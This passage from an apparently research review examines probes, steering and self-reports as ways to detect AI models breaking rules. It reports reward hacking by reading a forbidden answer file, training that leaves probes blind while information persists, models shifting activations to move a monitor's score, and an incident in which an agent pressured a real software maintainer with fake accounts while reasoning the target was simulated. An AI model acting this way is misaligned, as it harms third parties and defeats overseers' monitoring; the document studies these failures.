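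Part of this gap comes from scoring the answers with a keyword search, which missed advice in the third person, such as telling someone to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%. If the refined search didn't also lower the false alarm rate, the gap shrinks to between 15 and 27 points.

The probe's task was also easier because a case's source helped to predict whether it was hazardous. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A detector that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. Source can't fully explain the probe's performance, though. The physician wrote both cases in 24% of the pairs of one hazardous and one benign case, and even if all the probe's errors were among those pairs, its AUROC on them would be at least 0.92.

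Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through 33,732 medical concepts, which researchers can set by hand. The other three used Qwen. One set the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with hazards to the levels they had in correctly flagged cases. The remaining two pushed activations at layer 22 or 23 from the average for missed hazards towards the average for flagged ones. Each method could also make the model miss hazards it had previously flagged.

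| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
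| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

On Steerling-8B, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help. Intervening on random concepts corrected more misses and left the model flagging 44 of 132 hazards. If the model had flagged hazards at random at that rate, regardless of its earlier answers, it would have corrected 33% of its misses and lost 67% of its flags. The actual figures were 31% and 62%, so the intervention did little more than change answers at random.

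Setting the autoencoder features changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The change may also have been too small, since they set only 20 features and about 1,455 were active on a typical token. The random control changed no answers either, so the test can't show whether the model uses the features.

The evidence is strongest for pushing at layer 23. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction, but at strength 5 it produced a net gain of 10 detected hazards, while the random direction produced a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before running the control at strength 10. The counts also cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the model had become quicker to raise the alarm in general, which would correct some misses but also add false alarms.

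Basu and colleagues conclude that near-perfect internal knowledge doesn't translate into corrected answers. But the signal behind the 0.982 separates hazardous cases from benign ones, while they pushed the model along a different direction, which separates flagged hazards from missed ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.50. The experiment therefore tested whether the difference between flagged and missed hazards can be used to correct the misses, which leaves open whether the model's answers depend on the hazard signal.

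### From the first layer to layer 24

Researchers can find where in a network an intervention starts to matter by patching one layer after another. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, using instructions outside a model's task. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model acting as a customer-service agent. They averaged the activations at the prompt's last token over runs in which the model kept to its task, and inserted this average into runs in which it had followed the outside instruction. The flip rate is the share of these patched runs in which the model then kept to its task.

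A probe's accuracy at detecting such an instruction in a prompt was at least 80% at every layer, including the first. But the flip rate was only 3.6% at layer 1 and 15.5% at layer 16. It rose steeply from layer 19, reached 90.5% at layer 24, and was still 88.1% at the last layer.

Some prompts led to both outcomes when the model answered them repeatedly, so the two could be compared on identical text. On these prompts, the model kept to its task 57% of the time. The patch at layer 24 raised the rate to 93%. Patching in an average over runs in which the model had followed the instruction left the rate almost unchanged, at 54%, and a random vector of equal size lowered it to 15%. The improvement therefore depends on what the patch contains. At layers 28 to 32, even the average from runs that followed the instruction began to make the model keep to its task, so a high flip rate at those layers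 is weak evidence of which information matters.

Wen and colleagues sum this up as the model knowing early and acting late. For these prompts, they have good evidence that the activation at the last token has little influence on the outcome until about halfway through the network. Most of the signal at layer 24 had arrived from earlier layers, so the model does not make its decision there, and Wen and colleagues call the layer a leverage point. A layer's update has two parts, one from attention and one from a network that processes each token separately. Patching either part at layer 24 flipped only 21.4% of runs.

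The evidence that early layers recognise when an instruction lies outside the task is weaker. In a test that changed the instructions' surface form, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all. The early signal may therefore reflect particular words rather than whether an instruction belongs to the task.

The early patches had little effect, but the model might still recognise the instruction early, at the instruction's own tokens, and base its decision on that. The patches changed only the last token's activation. The instruction's tokens kept theirs, so later layers could copy the information to the last token again. The experiment separates the layer at which a probe can detect the instruction from the layers at which the last token's activation settles the outcome. The gap between these layers wouldn't give anyone more time to stop an agent,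 because they all run before the model writes its first word.

The other four models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same late rise. But the effect was much smaller on two public benchmarks with more varied wording, where the flip rate peaked at about 12%. When the instruction was inside retrieved text, as in the support ticket, the flip rate reached 43.3% at the last layer, and a random vector produced the same rate. A poor average may explain this, since an average from cleaner examples flipped 95.5% of runs in a smaller test. In agents, no patch to a single token controlled the outcome. This fits Fayyazi and colleagues' finding that violations often came back a few turns after an intervention.

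### Steering that raises obedience to any source

A developer sets a model's rules in a system prompt, which should take priority when a user asks for something that conflicts with it. Models often ignore this priority, but they readily defer to social cues such as expertise or majority opinion. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict early in processing whether a model would follow the system prompt, the user or neither. The researchers then tried to strengthen the system prompt's influence by steering the model along a direction, which they calculated as the difference between its activations in conflicts involving a majority opinion and those in conflicts between system and user.

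Steering made models more obedient to whichever instruction they already seemed more likely to follow, regardless of its source. In the support-ticket task, it could increase obedience to the request in the ticket as easily as to the developer's rule. Steering in random directions also increased obedience.

Steering succeeded in cases where the model already leaned towards the system prompt, but so did random directions, which have nothing to do with authority. Success in those cases therefore doesn't show that the steering direction represents the developer's authority. The early signals that the probes detect may still affect which instruction the model follows, but this experiment provides no evidence that they do. In Heo and colleagues' steering experiment, random directions lowered success, so the choice of direction did matter there.

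### A strict test on grammar

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) use a stricter test. They study grammar, which is not a rule of conduct because nobody instructs the model to obey it, and their models only assigned probabilities to sentences. But the test could also be used on rules of conduct.

They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 kinds of grammatical rule. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, they looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. They then set these features to zero and measured how the log-probability of each sentence changed, compared with removing an equal number of random features. If the features detect violations and make the model penalise them, three things should be true at the same layer:

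1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than with random features.
2. Grammatical sentences stay about as probable as before.
3. The effect is larger on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, again compared with random features.

The features often met the first criterion, and in two of the models they met it for all 13 kinds of rule. They met all three criteria with statistical significance for only one kind of rule in one model, GPT-2. The usual problem was that removing the features also made grammatical sentences more probable. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing them raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23, while removing random features changed both by about −0.02. Testing only ungrammatical sentences against a random control would therefore have made the features look like a violation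 detector.

The second criterion may be too strict, because it requires that the effect on grammatical sentences not differ significantly from the random control, and with many sentences even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, removing the features had an effect of 0.016 on grammatical sentences, less than the 0.029 for random features, but the features still failed the criterion. Hardy and Padó also point out that the relevant features may be spread over several layers, or that the autoencoders may not have found them. Their result is evidence against a small set of dedicated detectors, but the models may still use information about grammatical violations in some other form.

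The same three criteria would work for the support agent. Ablating the "unauthorized" direction should lead to more unapproved changes without affecting behaviour in the authorized twin, and both results should be clearer than those from ablating a random direction.

### Training against a readout

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built the readout into training. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and ran this experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

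The model had to read numbers from a file and combine them into an arithmetic expression equal to a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and prohibited reading a second file that contained the exact value. A correct solution after $n$ attempts earned a reward of $0.8 + 0.2/n$, and a failure earned nothing, so reading the forbidden file was an easy way to get the full reward.

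Fel and colleagues trained a probe to tell forbidden tool calls from permitted ones. As an alternative, they used a concept direction based on examples of cheating on software tasks, which came from Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). They took the highest score that any token in a run received and compared it with the other runs in a group of 32. With $s_i$ for the number of standard deviations above the group's average, the new reward for run $i$ is

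$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda s_i$$

where $\lambda$ is at most 0.4.

Under ordinary training, the share of runs in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a random direction made no difference, but penalising the real directions almost eliminated the behaviour within about ten updates. By the end of that training, the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so part of this success may come from another shortcut, which no rule forbade.

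The change carried over to a task not used in training, chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened that file in 30% of episodes, the model with ordinary training in 99%, and the models trained with the penalty in at most 0.4%.

This is good evidence that the score can serve as a training signal, but not that the direction causes the model to open the file. In most variants, the score was only a number subtracted from the reward, as an outside judge's verdict could be. In one variant, the activations came from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, which read the transcripts, and the penalty worked just as well. A program that checked which files the agent had opened and subtracted a fixed penalty might have had the same effect. The study's closest comparison worked in only one of three attempts, but it left out the runs in which the model had opened the file instead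 of penalising them.

A penalty on a readout can lower the score in two ways. Let $\tau$ be a run, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the model produces that run. The gradient of the average score, which training moves against, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[s(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta s(\tau)\right]$$

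The first part changes behaviour by making high-scoring runs less likely. The second part lowers the same run's score by changing its activations, so the model could keep opening the file while the probe stops responding. Most of the variants remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number.

Fel and colleagues also tried training with both parts. The model still stopped opening the file, but the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (guessing gets 50%). In the other variants, it ended at 87% to 90%. A newly trained probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the information was still in the activations but in a different form.

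To tell whether training has changed the behaviour or only the signal, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the probe, which here is the record of opened files. If the probe's score falls but the model keeps opening the file, only the signal has changed. Researchers can check whether the signal has survived by running old and new probes on a fixed set of transcripts. Fel and colleagues used transcripts from the original model, because a model that never opens the file provides no positive cases. Their test therefore shows what the trained model encodes when it reads a forbidden call, which may differ from what it would encode when making one.

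Goodfire's earlier *Features as Rewards* also found that its probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original. The probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B and supplied the reward for training the model to correct its false claims. Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. However, most of the 58% reduction in false claims came from corrections inserted while the model was writing. Only about 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, so the training tested the probes against a smaller change in behaviour than the 58% figure suggests.

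Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that monitors can lose their validity when training penalises what they flag. Fel and colleagues show an extreme case in a very small network. As the network trained, they repeatedly removed the direction for an unwanted feature, locating it again at least every ten steps. A linear probe then found almost no trace of the feature, but the network was 80% accurate right after a new removal, when it could have reached at most 65% without the feature. It was still using the feature in a non-linear form, which a non-linear probe could read almost perfectly.

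## What models report about their own rule-following

A developer can also ask a model whether it is about to break a rule. Asking takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's weights, and anyone can read the answer. How far to trust the answer depends on the exact question.

### Four questions for the support agent

Someone could put four questions to the agent with the support ticket:

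| Question | True answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is your rule? | Change nothing on an account without the user's approval | Read the prompt or the training data |
| Would this change break it? | Yes, because the user has not approved it | Compare the rule with the facts |
| What will you do? | Depends on the agent | Watch what it does next |
| What did you do? | Depends on the agent | Read the log of tool calls |

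The agent can get one of these right and the next one wrong. It can recite the rule and still misjudge whether a change breaks it. Even when it correctly says that the change would break the rule, it may make the change anyway. It can predict that it will leave the permissions alone, then change them after reading another page of the ticket. Afterwards, it can give a false account of its actions, as Fayyazi and colleagues' agents sometimes did.

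A model can easily report a rule that is in its prompt, because it can copy the text. If it learned the rule in training, it has to describe its own behavior without ever having been given the rule in words.

### A ban on five ingredients

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For one version, Agarwal took the model's own recipes for 900 dishes, replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and trained the model to imitate the results. For a second version, Agarwal used reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for leaving out more of the five ingredients. The training prompts never mentioned a ban.

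A third version was meant to teach the model that the ban applied only to itself. The training rewarded the model for leaving out the banned ingredients when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use.

Agarwal then tested each version on 100 new dishes:

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reward | Two-sided reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists its own ingredients and uses none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
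| Lists a chef's ingredients and includes at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Lists what a chef would use and it would avoid: banned ingredients named, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Told that it has been trained to avoid some ingredients, names at least one | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

The first two trained versions followed the ban in about nine dishes out of ten and almost never stated it. Agarwal concludes that both kinds of training reduced the model's ability to report the ban, and that the reward reduced it more than imitation did.

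"Reduced" can mislead here, because the untrained model had no ban to report. When it named garlic as something it would avoid, it was wrong about itself, since it used at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of dishes. Its score of 0.48 is better read as how often a model gets the right answers by guessing common ingredients. The two-sided version also reported a ban it rarely followed. It had the highest score for reporting the ban but followed it in only 3% of dishes. So training didn't remove an ability to report this ban, but the trained models had a true answer to give and gave it less often than a model that was guessing.

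A model that has learned a rule about itself should still be able to say that French chefs cook with butter, but the trained models mostly stopped mentioning the banned ingredients for anyone. Agarwal takes this to mean that they learned to suppress certain words in any context. Because the third test requires a model to write those same words, a low score may mean that the model can't easily write "garlic", even if it has the information that it avoids garlic. A yes-or-no question about each ingredient would have helped to show whether the model lacked the information or just had trouble writing the word.

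Agarwal also added to the imitation data 20 examples in which the model answers a question about itself by naming all five ingredients. The score on the third test stayed at 0.16. The score on the fourth test rose from 19% to 43%, but the model followed the ban less often, in 78% of dishes. Twenty examples is a small number among 900 recipes, and adding more might work.

### When the model's answer beats the probe

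Agarwal also trained probes to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which of the five ingredients the recipe would leave out. The best of eight probes was right 83.8% of the time, while always guessing "left out" would have been right 65.0% of the time. Some ingredients were left out much more often than others, with garlic missing from 19% of the recipes and heavy cream from 94%. Guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time, 6.4 points below the best probe.

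When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the model predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than both the probe and the base rates. Of the 500 predictions, covering five ingredients for each of 100 dishes, the model's answers were right on 439, the probe on 419 and the base rates on 387.

A lead of 20 predictions from a single run could partly be luck. The difference is four percentage points, and its standard error would be about two points if the predictions were independent. But Agarwal chose the best probe using the same dishes on which its result is reported, which favours the probe.

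A model's answer to a question can be more informative than a probe of its activations, even though the answer comes from those activations. A probe reads only one vector and can use only what a small classifier learned to extract from 900 examples. To answer, the model runs every layer again for each word, and each ingredient it lists becomes part of the text from which it works out the next. If the choice of ingredients takes shape only during writing, a probe at the end of the prompt won't find it there in a simple form. A study that compares its probe only with chance therefore can't show whether simply asking the model would have predicted better.

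The result is weaker evidence about rules than it seems. A recipe can lack soy sauce because of the ban or because the dish doesn't normally include it. The probe's whole advantage comes from soy sauce and sugar, where it beat the base rate by 14 and 16 points. Agarwal points out that these are the ingredients whose use varies most between cuisines, so the probe may be detecting the cuisine.

Second, the base rates don't match. A model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of its recipes leaves out garlic in at least 90% of them, yet garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes that the probe had to predict. Those recipes must come from a model, or a setting, in which the ban mostly had no effect. The comparison shows that a model can predict what its recipes will contain better than a probe can. Whether it can also predict when it will follow a learned ban is still an open question.

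The question was also very close to the task. Listing the ingredients for a dish is most of the work of writing the recipe, so the model was doing part of the task more than describing its behaviour. This is probably the best way to ask a model what it will do, and it suggests that asking will fail when answering the question and doing the task involve different considerations.

### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

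The clearest case of such a difference comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026, AISI set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately gave them internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners, tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

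At the time, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October it published a study of that question by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. By then, the software running the agent had replaced the agent's history with a summary, which is common in long tasks. The summary used the word "personas" for real people, so they first made this wording neutral. Then they added up to 16 clarifications. Some were facts about the maintainer's account, one was that attacking the project would affect real people, and another was that the maintainer was not among the authorised targets.

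Mythos 5 started from each version of the summary in two kinds of runs. In some, it continued its task for up to 50 turns while another model invented the results of its tool calls, so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, it was asked directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (preparing an attack also counted as continuing it). It answered the second of the four questions correctly, but the answer had no visible effect on what it did.

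Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section with explicit instructions not to attack the maintainer and to undo any earlier action against them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. This is concerning, as they note, but the 22 runs that the instructions did stop are just as informative. The facts already in the summary implied that the attack was forbidden, and one clarification came close to stating it, but neither had stopped any runs. The summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, so before the explicit instructions were added, Mythos 5 had to infer from the facts that it should not follow the plan in its own notes.

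In the support-ticket task, this would be an agent that reads "the user has not approved this change", says when asked that the change would break its rule, and makes the change anyway. It would leave the permissions alone only if someone wrote "do not change the permissions".

### Knowing violation, or answers to different questions

Mythos 5's violations were informed in the sense used by Fayyazi and colleagues, because the decisive facts were in the summary. The claim that the model knew it was harming someone and did it anyway is stronger. It requires that the model had also classed the attack as harmful in the same run in which it attacked.

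The answers don't show this, because they come from separate runs. A direct question about harm makes the model consider harm, and nothing in the task prompted it to. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the written reasoning in runs where models continued the attack, and found explicit consideration of harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model.

In a larger evaluation from the same study, with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 2% of runs. An alignment test examines a model's conduct rather than its skill. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers said that it was at least partly an alignment test. Mythos 5 could evidently work this out when asked, but that is weak evidence that it had already done so during the runs.

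The gap between models' answers and their behaviour also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack from a summary even though, when asked about the same summary, they said that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

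A model's answers to the two questions should be linked, since a simulated maintainer can't be harmed. But a model may say that an attack would harm a real person because that is the cautious answer about any attack, while still treating this maintainer as part of the exercise. For the three models whose gap nearly closed, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a mistake about who the target was explains the results at least as well as a knowing violation does.

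They don't rule out a knowing violation, though, because the study compares rates and not single runs. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model attacks and $r$ the share of answers in which it says that the maintainer is real. If each attacking run had an answer that the model would have given, the share of runs combining an attack with the answer "real" would be at least

$$a + r - 1$$

If a model always attacks and says "real" 90% of the time, it does both in 90% of runs. If it attacks in half of its runs and says "real" in half of its answers, the minimum share of runs in which it does both is zero, although the true share could be as high as 50%.

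For Mythos 5, the gap appeared with both questions, so a difference between the questions can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation, motivated reasoning, by which they mean reasoning that reaches the conclusion the model needs in order to continue, whatever the evidence. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that they were part of the exercise, and the researchers identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In 12%, it took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

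All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is not very surprising, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments are easier to find for a false conclusion than for a true one. It is more informative that Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, because this makes lack of ability an unlikely cause.

The best evidence comes from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, in which the researchers asked Mythos 5 the same question about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New information doesn't seem to explain this. A second model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It judged them to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence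 for a link in only one. Mythos 5 also rarely considered (in 9% of runs) that its tools might be simulated.

One could describe this drift as motivated reasoning or, in less loaded terms, as the model using its own earlier steps as evidence. After an agent has attacked someone for twenty turns, the transcript looks more like an exercise that permits the attack than it did before the attack began. Under either description, the answer depends on how far the agent has already gone, so it is a poor guide to the facts.

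Anthropic's replays of the incident fit this. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could hurt real people. When the warning came before the attack, Mythos 5 started the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this momentum. It also explains why AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since AISI added them after Mythos 5 had begun to act against the maintainer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's unedited replays.

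### Is a stated belief an excuse?

Anthropic argues that a model that fails to recognise harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and proceeds. Better information about its surroundings might help the first model but would do little for the second.

It can be hard to tell whether a model holds a false belief because of evidence or because the belief is convenient. In an earlier set of incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, and Anthropic defended the models by saying they had believed they were in a simulation. The post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* calls for better thinking about cases where a model may have reasoned its way to such a belief because it was convenient. In those tests, however, the prompt had told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, so they had good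 reason for their false belief. AISI's Mythos 5 had no such statement to rely on, and in the edited summaries it had several that said the opposite.

A model can also be right when it says it is in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a replication of a related incident, took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. It is hard to know what those models would do in an identical real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra and left it out of their main analysis of the incident. In 89% of its runs in the larger evaluation, its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

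Models' written reasons are still useful because they can reveal important differences that behaviour alone may not show. In the larger evaluation, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly wrote in its reasoning that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If these reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might go further where the obstacles are smaller, even though both models would get the same perfect score for compliance.

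All of this evidence comes from the models' actions and writing. Measuring Mythos 5's activations during the attack along a direction for "this person is real" could show whether that information was active while the model was acting or only when someone asked. This measurement would need the usual probe controls, since the word "real" appeared throughout the edited summaries.

### Noticing a change in one's own activations

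If a model could observe its own activations, we could learn about them by asking it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this by steering a model along the direction for a concept and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt gave no hint of the concept, so the model could not get the answer from the text. The best models both reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

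In March 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald measured how often a model detects an injected concept separately from how often it names the concept correctly. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, detected up to 53.9% of injected concepts with no false positives, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases. The 13.9% is therefore the figure to compare with Lindsey's 20%.

The absence of false claims shows that these reports depend on the activations in some way, because a model that sometimes said "yes" at random would also say it when nothing had been injected. An injection could still push a model towards answering "yes" to any question, which researchers can check by asking unrelated questions during the injection.

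Detecting an injected concept requires much less information than identifying it. A model needs only a signal that its activations are unusual, and that signal can be the same for every concept. If a model detects an injection but can't identify the concept, it may guess a plausible one. Its report would then be confident but partly invented, and a reader would have no way to tell which part was true.

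Reporting one's reasons for breaking a rule is harder still. The support agent would have to identify both what its activations represent, such as the lack of approval, and which of those representations led to the tool call. Models do poorly on the first task in the injection experiments, which don't test the second. The experiments also use a disturbance that researchers deliberately made strong. An agent's ordinary encoding of "the user has not approved this" is not a disturbance, so a detector of unusual activations wouldn't be expected to respond to it.

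Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about their unmodified activations. They measured the model's activation along a chosen direction for sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. Then they showed the model a series of these sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to that measurement, and had it predict the label for a new sentence.

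Llama-3.1-8B got better at this with more examples. It did best when the direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. It did worse on principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and worst on the lower-ranked ones. On all of them it stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what they represent.

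Even this may be too generous for the moral direction. The labels largely follow from the content of the sentences, so a person could learn to predict many of them from the examples, without access to the model. The study lacks a text baseline, such as a different model that sees the same sentences and labels. If that model did equally well, the first model's success would show that it understands morality in the sentences, not that it can observe itself. Ji-An and colleagues say that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

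### Raising and lowering a signal on request

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can change their activations when asked. After the labelled examples, they told the model to imitate one of the two labels. In one condition, the model wrote its own sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a random sentence, and the model only had to process it. The second condition is a stricter test because a model that writes its own sentence can produce a "moral" activation just by writing about something moral.

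They measured the effect as the difference between the average scores under the two instructions, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1 + \sigma_0)}$$

Here $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the average scores when the model imitates label 1 and label 0, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, using the score to tell which instruction the model received gives an AUROC of 0.76 when $d$ is 1, 0.92 when $d$ is 2, and 0.5, the same as guessing, when $d$ is 0.

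The effect was largest for the moral direction and grew with the number of examples, up to 256. It was generally stronger in deeper layers and in larger models, and stronger in Llama 3 than in Qwen 2.5. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could push the score beyond its normal range. With supplied sentences, the effect was much smaller, and close to zero in early layers, but it did not disappear.

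The main control was to measure directions that the examples had not targeted, and these shifted too. For the highest-ranked principal components, examples aimed at a component usually shifted it less than examples aimed at other directions did. The models were therefore not precisely adjusting one quantity without changing others.

"Control" may also be too strong a word for the result with supplied sentences. The activations for a sentence reflect everything before it, including the instruction to imitate label 1, so some shift would occur even if the model did nothing like regulating itself. The same ambiguity affects Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 finding that a concept still appears in the Jacobian lens when a model is told to ignore it. If models had full control over the concept, the instruction to ignore it should have removed it.

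Whatever the mechanism, a score can move without any change in the text, since it still moved in the stricter condition, where the researchers fixed the text. This limits what internal measurements can establish, because a probe's score may fall when the agent is less likely to break its rule or when something in the prompt has shifted the activations along the probe's direction. The size of this problem in real use is unclear. The models were from 2024, the effect without freely written text was small, and the examples carried labels from the same direction the researchers were measuring, which a working agent would not normally see. The experiment also didn't test whether a shifted score hides a forbidden action, since the models took no actions.

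The same result matters when researchers use self-reports to confirm a probe. Suppose the support agent says that it will leave the permissions alone, and a probe predicts the same. The two may not be independent evidence, because the question mentions permissions and rules, and the activations after it reflect that. Both may describe an agent that someone has just reminded of its rule, whereas the agent gets no reminder when it handles tickets normally. Researchers can avoid this by recording activations in a run without the question and asking it in a copy of that run, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they compared Mythos 5's answers with its behaviour.
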